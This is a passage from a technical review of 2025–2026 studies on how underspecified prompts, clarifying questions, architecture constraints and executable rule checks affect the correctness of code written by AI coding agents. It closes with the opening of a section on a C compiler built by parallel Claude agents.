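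GPT-4o was an old model by the time the experiment appeared. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT the following month, as only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Current models probably guess more of the unstated rules correctly, which would reduce the full template's advantage. In Dhuri's study, the list of rules made the least difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose output had only 12 defects without the list and 4 with it.

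Newer models still miss unstated rules. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, removed details from 49 short programming problems and tested whether the generated programs followed them anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 94.3% of the tests for the remaining requirements. Among the programs that passed, an average of 54.5% per problem broke at least one of the removed rules. Some of these rules were impossible to guess. One problem was to write a function that swaps capital and small letters, and the removed rule was to reverse the text if it contained no letters. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would misjudge an ordinary request.

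Asking the model again may not reveal the gap either. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, write ten programs per task for short Python tasks with deliberately flawed descriptions. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically and wrongly. Ten versions of the meeting function could likewise all start the working day at 08:00 when the company opens at 09:00, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

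## What happens when details are removed from a task description

In benchmark experiments, researchers keep the task and its tests fixed and vary only the description. This lets them separate the effect of the description's text from the effect of the planning behind it, which the experiment with 72 developers could not do.

### From a bare function header to a full description

*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) used 284 tasks from two benchmarks. The 164 from HumanEval are short Python exercises. The 120 from ParEval involve scientific computing in C++, and half require OpenMP, a system for spreading work over several processor cores. For each task, GPT-4.1 turned the reference solution into a long step-by-step description. The researchers edited or regenerated 25 of these descriptions until a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, could reliably solve the tasks from them.

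They then shortened each description in three ways: summarizing it in 10 to 200 words, selecting paragraphs at random, and removing a block of consecutive sentences. The barest version had only the function's header, which gives its name and inputs. Each task ended up with 41 prompts. These form a partial order, because a 100-word summary has more detail than a 50-word one, but neither has a fixed rank against a text that lacks half its paragraphs.

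Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of the HumanEval tasks when given only the header. It solved 80% with a 50-word summary, 86% with 100 words, 92% with 200 words and 86% with the full description, so text beyond a short paragraph made little difference. On the OpenMP tasks, more text kept improving the results. The model solved 48% with only the header, 80% with 200 words and 97% with the full description. It solved 67% with ParEval's own description.

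The gain on the harder tasks overstates what a better specification can do, because the long descriptions came from the solutions and explain how to write the program as well as what it must do. One ParEval task asks for an inverse Fourier transform, and a function for the ordinary, forward transform (FFT) is already available. ParEval's description states the goal and gives an example. The ten-word summary, "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform", outlines the whole method, so a developer would have to solve the hard part of the task before writing it.

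To find out which details mattered, Zi and colleagues had another model label the contents of each summary. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal, whatever their length. The longer ones, which led to higher pass rates, more often also covered the input and output formats, the core behaviour, edge cases and a breakdown into steps, so these details are the most likely causes of the improvement. But the researchers did not add or remove them one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

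Leaving out parts of a description can do more harm than shortening the whole. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 75% of the HumanEval tasks when given four fifths of the paragraphs, fewer than when given a 50-word summary of the whole text. In the published example, the selected paragraphs are also out of order, which may explain some of the loss.

### Altering short and long descriptions

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compares HumanEval, whose descriptions average 231 characters, with 1,055 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A contest problem usually has a description, a list of limits, the input and output formats, and worked examples.

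GPT-5 mini altered the descriptions in three separate ways, producing 3,651 new prompts. A second model checked them all, and three researchers checked a sample of 100. Ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then each wrote one program per prompt. The last two columns of the table show how many programs newly passed for each one that newly failed, averaged over the models.

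| Alteration | Change in pass rate, HumanEval | Change in pass rate, LiveCodeBench | Newly passing per newly failing, HumanEval | Newly passing per newly failing, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one requirement | −11.8 points | −0.9 points | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Use vaguer words, such as "arrange" for "sort" | −7.1 points | −0.2 points | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Add typing and formatting errors | About −1 point | −0.4 points | Not reported | Not reported |

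When the wording was made vaguer, four HumanEval programs newly passed for every ten that newly failed. On LiveCodeBench, the numbers of new passes and new failures were almost equal. Larger models were no less affected than small ones. On HumanEval, the scores of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each fell by 9.7 points when a requirement was missing.

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy, where one part of a description supplies what another part has lost. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible total of *n* distinct positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to *k*. The altered version omits "distinct positive". Taken literally, it allows five 1s when *n* is 5 and *k* is 4, for a total of 5. But the description still includes an example with these values and the answer 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6), from which a careful reader can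 work out that repeated numbers are not allowed.

As further evidence, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to a model's next piece of output. On LiveCodeBench, the input and output formats and the examples received 30–50% of the attention. This doesn't show that the models used those parts to fill in the missing requirement. Deleting the example along with the requirement would test this better.

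Redundancy also seems to be only part of the explanation, judging by the published counts. On both benchmarks, vaguer wording broke about one in six of the programs that had worked. Deleting a requirement broke about 20% of them on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench. The net loss on LiveCodeBench is small largely because about three quarters of the original programs had failed, which left many for an altered prompt to fix. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 had failed only seven tasks, so at most seven could newly pass.

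Averaging the ratios also makes deletion look less harmful than it was. Deleting a requirement did some harm even in LiveCodeBench's long problem descriptions. Over all ten models, it fixed 294 programs and broke 387, a ratio of 0.76. GPT-5 mini, the best of the ten on these problems, fell from 52.5% to 48.5%.

### A deleted limit that led to the right algorithm

Some of the gains seem to be due to more than chance. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the program is given the lengths of the roads between cities and must find the shortest route that visits every city, starting and finishing anywhere.

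Suppose three roads, of lengths 2, 3 and 4, meet in one central city. A round trip covers every road twice, which makes 2 × 9 = 18. Since the traveller doesn't have to return, the journey can leave out the way back from the last city to the first. The saving is greatest when these two cities are as far apart as possible, here 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The general rule is

shortest journey = 2 × total length of all roads − longest direct route between two cities

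Given the original description, the model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route, which gives 18 − 4 = 14. The altered description left out only the line that limited each road's length to 10⁹. Given this version, the model searched for the city farthest from a starting point and then for the city farthest from that one. This finds the longest route, and the program passed.

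Akli and colleagues call such a line a misleading cue, a familiar piece of text that triggers a memorised solution to a different problem. The deletion clearly changed the program, but the reason for the change is a guess. In their account, the limit and the example's warning about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store) together led the model to a shortcut that works only for star-shaped networks. But the shortcut fails even on a star of three roads meeting in one city, and is right only when there is a single road. The overflow warning also probably stayed in the text, since the alteration was meant to remove just one requirement.

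In another problem, a traveller can exchange each country's currency for the next country's, and the program must maximise how much of the last country's currency the traveller ends up with. The model worked backwards from the last country and missed money that could pass through several exchanges. When "countries" and "currency" became "entities" and "resource", the model worked forwards and got the right answer. The researchers suggest that the financial vocabulary prompted the backward method.

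They also classified the 54 LiveCodeBench problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a deletion. In 21 cases, the original program used the right algorithm but read its input in the wrong format. They attributed 19 of the other failures to a limit that had suggested the wrong algorithm, and nine to a limit that had led to a faulty optimisation. They found no convincing link in four cases and attributed the last to a memorised template.

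The researchers cite 47 problems that improved for at least two models and got worse for none as evidence that these effects are systematic. However, chance produces a good deal of such overlap. After vaguer wording, 69 problems improved for two or more models, compared with about 58 expected if each model's gains had fallen on the 1,055 problems at random. After a deletion, 27 did, compared with about 31 expected. The models also wrote only one program per prompt, so any small change in the text could have changed the result on a borderline problem, for better or worse. Akli and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and say that confirming the causes will take controlled experiments.

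Familiar function names can also help. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on HumanEval was 95.7% with the original descriptions and 96.3% when the descriptions were reworded but the functions kept their names. It dropped to 89.0% when the functions were also renamed. HumanEval is old and widely copied, so the original names may have helped the model recall correct solutions.

Real limits still belong in a specification, because deleting details broke more programs than it fixed. Including a worked example is a better safeguard than leaving limits out. The description of the road problem included an example with the answer 11, but the faulty program returned 14. The models in this study could not run their code, but a coding agent that ran the example would have found the mistake.

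### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent can also ask for a missing detail if it notices the gap. *Ambig-SWE* used GPT-4o to shorten 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified so that they described each problem only in general terms. Agents received either the short or the full report, and a simulated user who had the full report answered their questions.

When the prompt did not mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. When it invited them to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the short reports and unnecessary questions about 8% of the full ones. Telling it that missing details were critical to success reduced these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any of the prompts in this test.

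Gaps are harder to notice when they only appear during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks. Half the tasks were changes to software and half were database queries. One query had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the task didn't define "quick". The agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about one of these gaps. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

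| Model | Software, everything stated | Software, agent decides when to ask | Database, everything stated | Database, agent decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |

The benchmark's design explains part of this collapse. The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, and an agent had to close every gap to succeed. An agent with a 60% chance of closing each of four gaps would close all four only 13% of the time. The share of gaps closed better measures how well the agents noticed them. It ranged from 24% to 36% on the software tasks, so even these 2026 models missed most gaps.

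Reading the task description carefully is not enough to find the missing details. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the description. An agent that has to ask all its questions before exploring the environment will therefore miss many of these details.

### How much the answers help

When the prompt in *Ambig-SWE* required models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, and the older Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54% of its own. Sonnet tended to explore the code first and ask only for what it could not find there.

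Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tested whether it matters which questions an agent asks. One model wrote questions about shortened bug reports, and a separate agent received the answers and tried to fix the bugs. These are the results for 250 reports:

| What the agent received | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Short report only | None | 22.4% |
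| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Answers to questions from a small model trained for the purpose | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report | None | 41.6% |

The small model did as well as GPT-5 while asking about 40% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that a user could answer and that concerned the most useful details. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure were most strongly linked to success, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, though the estimates are too uncertain for a firm ranking. Asking for the stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the crash, is useful because the user can copy it, whereas few users could say in what order a program's internal components run.

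Poor questions can cancel out the benefit of good ones. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. Success levelled off as the agent asked more questions, and the share that a user could answer fell.

Newer models still don't find out everything they need. *SWE-Clar* instructed all nine models in its experiment on Upwork jobs to question the client before coding. GPT-6 Astra then passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. The models typically stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the original request. Many programs passed anyway, so the models evidently worked out other requirements from the files or guessed them correctly.

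Li and colleagues tested the timing of questions on two small models, and both did much better when they finished asking before they started coding. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of the tasks this way, but 26% when it could keep asking while it coded. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39% and 13%. The researchers suspect that the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Questions during the work were essential in the database tasks, but this may not conflict with the result in *SWE-Clar*, where the agents could inspect the client's files before they finished asking. The safest order is probably to explore first, then ask, then write code.

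A coding agent can explain a requirement correctly and still fail to implement it. In one *SWE-Clar* task, Luna explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program converted the malformed data into an empty list and returned an empty result instead of an error. An acceptance criterion for malformed data would have given the agent something to test.

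The user's answers matter too. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models turn requests of about 13 tokens, for things like a game or a website, into full requirement documents by questioning simulated users who were precise, vague or inclined to change their minds. Each requirement in a reference document scored 1 if the model's document covered it, 0 if it omitted it and −1 if it contradicted it. The average score was 0.61 with precise users, 0.43 with vague ones and 0.44 with those who changed their minds.

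GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds with a precise user but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague one. Only 8% of its questions to vague users clarified a requirement, yet its documents scored 0.68, the best result with these users. It must have guessed many of the requirements correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol also simulated the users, which may have given it an advantage. With a vague user, a model that guesses well can evidently produce a better document than one that asks more productive questions, but the user still has to check which guesses are right.

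## Architecture rules: when they help and when they cost correctness

Most of the requirements in those experiments describe what a program should do, but a specification can also contain structural constraints, which are rules about how the code is built. Results from two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on whether these constraints help. In one, programs scored more than three points higher out of ten when the agent had a description of the architecture. In the other, agents passed about 30 percentage points fewer test assertions when the prompt included several structural constraints.

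### A working program with a flat design

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had agents write the server side of a task-management application. It has 25 routes, each pairing a web address with an action, such as assigning a task to a user. In the intended architecture, a router receives every request, five services handle users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications, and an event bus carries messages between the services.

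The services must not call one another or read one another's data. When someone assigns a task, the task service publishes an event on the bus, and the notification service responds by creating the notification. This separation should make it easier to change one service without touching the rest, but it makes some features harder to build. For example, a new comment should trigger a notification to the person responsible for the task, but the comment service doesn't have that person's name and must not request it from the task service. In the best solutions, the router supplied the name when it created the comment. Other programs used awkward workarounds or quietly broke the rule.

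To find out what an agent does without architectural guidance, Canedo ran three trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the features, routes and data fields. The programs had all 25 routes and a working demo. But none had an event bus, and the code that handled the requests used one shared data store. A second copy of Sonnet 4.6 judged the programs on four criteria, each out of ten:

| Criterion | Features only | With a prose description of the architecture |
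|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Compliance with the rules | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Average | 5.08 | 8.42 |

Almost three quarters of the gap comes from the first two criteria, which penalise the features-only programs for breaking rules the agent had never seen. Completeness is also slightly biased, because it covers the architecture's components as well as the features. Code quality gives the fairest comparison, with a gap of 1.67 points, but there were only three trials on each side.

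The trials show that Sonnet 4.6 doesn't introduce this architecture unasked, but not whether it should. For a small service that keeps everything in memory, a shared store may be good enough, and an unrequested event bus would look like over-engineering.

An automated check barely detected the difference, scoring the features-only programs 96.8% for compliance with the architecture and the others 100%. It looked for violations by reading imports, the statements that let one file use code from another, and found no forbidden ones. A program can pass such a check without having the intended structure.

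### Five ways to describe one architecture

In the main experiment, Canedo wrote the same architecture in five formats and tested each format three times on each of six models. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest.

| Format | How it presents the architecture | Sonnet score | Flash score | Routes in Flash's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
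| Prose | Paragraphs, as in a design document | 8.42 | 5.75 | 33% |
| Mermaid | Diagrams written as text, numbered rules and reasons for the main decisions | 8.50 | 6.00 | 33% |
| OpenAPI | A diagram and rules, plus a formal description of every route and its data | 8.42 | 6.50 | 33% |
| C4 | The system's parts and connections, from the whole down to the details | 8.33 | 6.83 | 67% |
| TypeScript interfaces | The exact functions of each service, with their data types, plus rules about imports | 8.42 | 6.67 | 100% |

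In the TypeScript version, the task service includes the line `assign(taskId: string, assigneeId: string): Task`, which means that assigning a task takes two text identifiers and returns the task. The agent can copy this line and write the function behind it. With the prose version, it first has to work out which functions the service needs and what data each should take. Canedo suggests that the interfaces gave the weakest model a checklist and spared it from translating prose into functions. Stronger models can do that themselves, and Sonnet, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 produced every route from every format.

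The improvement from 33% to 100% is less certain than it looks. All of Flash's results are multiples of a third, which is what three trials would give if the checker recognised either all or none of each program's routes. In that case, typed interfaces raised the number of successful trials from one to three, which could easily be luck. The checker's exact count of routes doesn't remove the variation between runs of a model, though Canedo argues that it makes a statistical test of this improvement unnecessary.

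The judge's scores vary too. Canedo measures the effect of format as the gap between a model's average scores with its best and worst formats. The gap was 0.17 points for Sonnet, 0.92 for GPT-5 and between 0.83 and 2.42 for the four weaker models. Even if format made no difference, the averages for five formats with three trials each would typically span about one point, judging by the variation among Sonnet's trials. Chance could therefore explain the gaps for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash, and Sonnet's gap is unusually small. The largest gap, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is mainly due to a score of 4.50 with typed interfaces, the format that seemed to help Flash most.

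Weaker models may still need more structure in a specification. Prose was the lowest-scoring format for three of the four weaker models. Canedo also cites BaxBench, an earlier benchmark of server programs, where OpenAPI descriptions led to success rates 5.8% to 9.6% higher than prose did.

The formats also differ in content. Typed interfaces specify the name and inputs of every function, and the OpenAPI version contains most of what is in the Mermaid version plus a full description of the routes. Canedo reviewed the five texts and judged them equivalent, but nobody else checked this.

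For a strong model, token use may be a better reason than score to choose a format. Sonnet used 433,000 tokens per trial with the prose version and 1,060,000 with the Mermaid version, and scored almost the same. It used many of the extra tokens to rewrite code that already compiled, so that the code matched the specification more closely.

### Adding constraints to a fixed interface

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, kept the required behaviour the same and added structural constraints. Each agent had to build the server for Conduit, a blogging site where users publish articles, comment on them and follow one another. Every prompt began with the same OpenAPI description, about 500 lines defining 19 operations. The same test suite sent 32 requests to each server and checked 291 assertions about the replies, such as whether an article has a title.

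Every prompt named a web framework, a library that handles the routine work of a server, and could add up to three constraints. One required four layers, each in its own folder: request handling, business rules, data structures, and data access. Another required a particular database. The third required an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program treat database rows as ordinary objects. Eight frameworks and ten combinations of constraints made 80 tasks.

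The averages below are calculated from the published results for the eight more capable combinations of model and agent framework. The models include GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5.

| Level | Constraints besides the web framework | Assertions passed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 78% |
| L1 | Layers or a database | 67% |
| L2 | Two of the three | 53% |
| L3 | Layers, a database and an ORM | 49% |

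The loss from L0 to L3 ranged from 14 to 45 points. Even the best combination at L3, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, passed every assertion in only 8.3% of its runs, although it passed 78.6% of the assertions on average. The agents also read about three times as much text at L3 as at L0, which made the constrained programs more expensive to produce.

Dente and colleagues estimated the cost of each constraint by comparing tasks that were identical except for that one constraint:

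| Constraint | Change in assertions passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a separate server | −19.3 points |
| SQLite, a database kept in a single file | −14.3 points |
| Four layers | −9.1 points |
| The ORM SQLAlchemy (Python) | −1.5 points |
| The ORM Sequelize (JavaScript) | −0.6 points |

Databases accounted for most of the loss in correctness. The rule about layers, which is closest to what people usually mean by architecture, reduced correctness about half as much as PostgreSQL did. The effects of the ORMs are too small to distinguish from zero.

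The average loss was still 28 points without a scoring penalty that could have exaggerated the decline. Under that penalty, a program that broke any structural constraint got zero for all its assertions. The agents mostly built what the constraints required, but the resulting programs behaved incorrectly.

Some added constraints coincided with better results. MiniMax-M2.5 passed slightly more assertions when the prompt required only layers. GPT-5.2 passed 27% of assertions when the prompt required layers and PostgreSQL, and 48% when it also required an ORM. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the ORM clarified how the program should access its data. These gains are uncertain because each figure comes from only four tasks.

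### Flask, FastAPI and Django

The choice of framework mattered about as much as the other constraints. This table gives the share of assertions passed with each of three Python frameworks, averaged over all levels. The last column also includes an older and much weaker model, Qwen3-235B.

| Framework | GPT-5 mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | Average of three models |
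|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 37.8% | 72.6% | 74.9% | 68.9% | 49.3% |
| Django | 33.7% | 66.5% | 32.1% | 17.4% | 25.4% |
| FastAPI | 21.4% | 24.7% | 63.1% | 28.9% | 24.2% |

In Flask, the code states which function answers which request, and little else happens automatically. Django relies more on conventions, and automatically finds and connects many parts of the program if they are in the expected places. FastAPI reads the data types written in the code and rejects requests that don't match before the developer's function runs. Dente and colleagues think this implicit behaviour causes the trouble. An agent can write a correct function and still get the wrong result because of a default that appears nowhere in its code.

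The explanation fits the averages, but the researchers did not test it separately, and it doesn't fit every combination of model and agent. GPT-5 mini in OpenHands did nearly as well with Django as with Flask, and Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent did much better with FastAPI than with Django. Hono, a JavaScript framework about as explicit as the best-performing ones, had the lowest average of the eight, 18.5%. Dente and colleagues suggest this is because Hono needs an adapter to run on the experiment's platform, and models may have seen few examples of this step.

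A developer with no reason to prefer one framework over another could therefore choose an explicit one, or first test the agent on a small part of the program. Switching frameworks in an existing Django project just to suit the agent would rarely make sense.

### Database errors behind the failures

GPT-5.2 classified the failed runs of two models from their server logs and test results. In about 71% of each model's failures, the server started and had the right routes but gave wrong replies. Most of the rest were servers that did not start or incomplete programs. An author independently labelled 50 of the wrong-reply cases and agreed with GPT-5.2 on the cause in 49.

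For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the most common cause of wrong replies was a faulty database query, at 25.5%. Such a query runs without an error but returns the wrong data. Suppose, for example, that a program requests all articles with their tags. The database returns one row for each tag, so an article with three tags appears three times unless the program combines the rows. Every article in the list is real, so only a test that counts them reveals the mistake.

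Another 21.2% of the wrong replies came from crashes during database operations, usually because the agent had misused the ORM. Together, these two kinds of database error account for about a third of the model's failed runs. Adding an ORM seemed to reduce correctness so little because Dente and colleagues could only compare it with programs that already used a database through hand-written queries, and those programs had database errors of their own.

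MiniMax-M2.5 failed less often and for different reasons. Half of its 20 wrong-reply failures occurred because the Fastify framework rejects certain requests with an empty body, such as a request to mark an article as a favourite, which needs no data beyond the address. An agent would have seen the error if it had sent this request to its own server.

Agents also struggle to add features to existing programs. Dente and colleagues removed features from five finished Conduit projects, all with layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and had agents put the features back. The agents could see from the existing code how to follow the structure. GPT-5.2 passed every test in 50% or 55% of runs, depending on the agent framework, and the other models did so in 13% to 48%. These rates are well above the 8.3% for complete programs, but the agents had much less to write. The study had no version of these projects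 without the constraints for comparison, so its results cannot show how much the structure contributed to the failures.

### Why both results can hold

Canedo scores programs on having the intended structure, while Dente and colleagues score them on behaving correctly. A description of the architecture can raise a program's structure score and lower the same program's correctness score.

Canedo's experiment would probably have missed a loss of correctness, because its checker counts a route if the program contains code to handle it, but does not send a request to see whether the reply is right. Most of the failed Conduit servers had the right routes, so they could have scored full coverage on this check. Where Canedo did test function, the architecture did not help, since Sonnet delivered every route and a working demo without it.

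The experiments also added different requirements. Canedo's service kept its data in memory and used no outside libraries, so the agent could follow the architecture without learning any new technology. Most of the loss in *Constraint Decay* came from databases. Its rule about layers, the closest equivalent to Canedo's architecture, caused a nine-point loss. Sonnet's well-structured programs may have lost a similar amount of correctness, or none.

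The loss from requiring a database is also a poor reason to leave databases out of a specification. The Conduit tests run once against a freshly started server, so a program that isn't required to use a database can keep every article in memory and still pass. On a real site, the articles would disappear at the next restart. Programs at L0 could therefore pass by solving an easier problem than a real blogging site has to solve. If data has to survive a restart, the specification should require it and come with tests that run against a real database.

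Layers, by contrast, don't benefit users directly. They are meant to make later changes easier, but neither experiment had an agent extend its finished program. So nobody has shown that layers are worth the nine points, or that they would slow the decay of agents' programs as they grow. A rule about layers is probably not worthwhile for a prototype, but it may well be for a program that several people will maintain for years, provided someone tests the behaviour as carefully as the structure.

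Both experiments used models that are no longer the strongest. Newer models may lose less correctness when given architecture rules, especially on routine database work, but with any model it is worth testing whether the routes return the right responses, not only whether they exist.

### Rules that a program checks

In both experiments, the agents received the architecture as text, and the researchers checked compliance only afterwards. An alternative is to turn the rules into checks that run while the agent works.

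*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does this with the rules in a project's instruction file. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For instance, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule for backend tests only. A coding agent then writes a short program to check the rule, and developers can read and correct the program before using it.

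ContextCov uses different types of check for different rules. The instruction file for the code editor VS Code bans the command `npm run compile`, so ContextCov puts a small program in front of `npm` that blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent. The same file lists the four subfolders that belong in the editor's `workbench` folder. If the agent creates a file outside them, a path check reports the violation and suggests a better place. Other checks trace the imports between files to detect when a lower layer uses a higher one. Some rules need judgement, such as one against using another component's stored settings. ContextCov passes these to a language model, which can warn the agent but not block it.

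Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. The agent had the instruction file in every condition.

| Feedback while the agent worked | Patches without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks did not reduce correctness and may have improved it. With them, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed without feedback, but failed nine that it had solved without it. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because the agent could make up to five rounds of corrections with either kind of feedback. The result probably differs from that of *Constraint Decay* because the agent was repairing existing projects, not building a layered program around a database, and the rules mostly described how those projects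 already worked.

The figures for violations are weaker evidence, because the checks that guided the agent also graded its final patches. People examined 384 of the violations that the checks had found in the projects and judged about 83% to be real, so some of the improvement may come from satisfying checks that enforced a rule incorrectly. When Opus 4.5 reviewed the final patches instead, it found no problems in 30.1% of those written with ContextCov and 29.2% of those written without feedback. The 50.3% in the table is also doubtful, because the paper gives exactly the same figures for Opus 4.5's own rating of those patches. One set of results may have been entered in both places.

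Sharma generated the instruction files from the projects' existing documentation, so they may be clearer than the files developers write. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three similar tools throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant it for only one folder. Sharma accepts the resulting false alarms because they push developers to write more precise rules.

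### Checks for the connections a feature needs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpec*, apply automatic checks to new features in existing projects. A model splits the request into smaller requirements and works out, for each one, which functions and classes have to work together. It has to support every link in this chain with evidence from both the request and the existing code. It then writes two sets of checks:

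- Architecture checks test whether each part exists, whether the parts are connected as planned and whether the data gets from one to the next.
- Behaviour checks test the results, including edge cases and changes to stored data.

The agent runs the checks after its edits and keeps working until they all pass or it reaches a limit on its work. No person writes or approves the checks, so if the model has misunderstood the request, they can contain the same misunderstanding.

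In the best-known result from this work, agents passed 71.8% of the tests when the design was given as executable checks and 43.8% when the same design was written as text. That comparison covers only the 30 tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words. On tasks with shorter instructions, agents did about equally well with either version. Text in the prompt is easier to overlook as the work gets longer, whereas a failed check brings the missing part back to the agent's attention.

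One task was to add tracing to MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, so that it could follow a request through several modules. The agent with the text version found the main parts but missed some of the connections between them. It used the wrong condition to choose how to handle each record, left out an import between two modules and did not finish the code that converts the records to another format. Many of the functions existed, but the program passed only 56.7% of the tests.

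Over all 30 tasks, the gain was much smaller than 28 points. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Wang and colleagues also removed each set of checks in turn:

| Version | Tests passed | Tasks fully solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of checks | 70.7% | 9 | $0.18 |
| Behaviour checks only | 66.6% | 7 | $0.16 |
| Architecture checks only | 64.0% | 6 | $0.13 |
| No checks | 62.6% | 7 | $0.09 |

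Architecture checks did little by themselves and somewhat more when combined with behaviour checks. The full version cost twice as much as the one with no checks. With 30 tasks, differences of a few points are uncertain, but the ranking is plausible given what went wrong in the Conduit programs. Most of those programs already had the required structure, so checking it again would have helped few of them. Testing their database queries would have found more of the faults.

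CodeSpec's architecture checks cover the connections a feature needs, such as one function calling another, rather than layers. If a necessary call is missing, the feature doesn't work, so these checks can improve correctness directly. Checks on layers mainly protect the design for later, because a program with the wrong layers can still work correctly.

### Rules the code already breaks

On an existing project, a structural rule can be false on the day someone writes it. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched the instruction files of thousands of open-source projects for rules about which parts of the code may import which others. They found 357 sentences with such rules but could turn only 176 of them, containing 184 separate rules, into automatic checks.

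At least 33 of the rules (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. In 26 cases, all the imports that broke the rule were older than the project's first instruction file. Several of these rules describe a change in progress. One project bans imports of the interface library MUI because the team is removing it, but the code contained 132 such imports when the rule was added and 74 at the end of the study.

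An agent working on that project gets a rule along with dozens of examples that break it. A check of the whole project would also report all the old imports, and an agent told to clear every violation might rewrite files unrelated to its task. ContextCov has a setting that avoids this by limiting the check to changed code.

Only 14 of 7,480 later changes to code covered by the rules added a forbidden import. Changes with visible signs of an agent's help did so about 1.8 times as often as the others, but with five cases in the first group and nine in the second, the difference could be due to chance. An automatic check on imports may therefore catch little in a typical month, though it takes almost no resources to run.

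Ghimire and Damian recommend that such a rule state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the MUI project, it could read: "New code must not import MUI. Existing imports may stay until we replace them."

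## A C compiler written by agents against a strict test suite

Tests and an existing program can describe nearly all the required behaviour of some programs, such as a C compiler. C has a published standard, large test suites already exist, and an established compiler like GCC can supply the right result for almost any program.

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote such a compiler from scratch in the language Rust. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gives these figures:

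| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agents working in parallel | 16 |
| Claude Code sessions | Nearly 2,000, over two weeks |
| Tokens read and written | 2 billion and 140 million |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 |
| Size of the compiler | About 100,000 lines |
| Tests passed | 99% on most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests |
| Programs it could compile | The Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families, SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis, FFmpeg, QEMU and the game Doom |

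### What served as the specification

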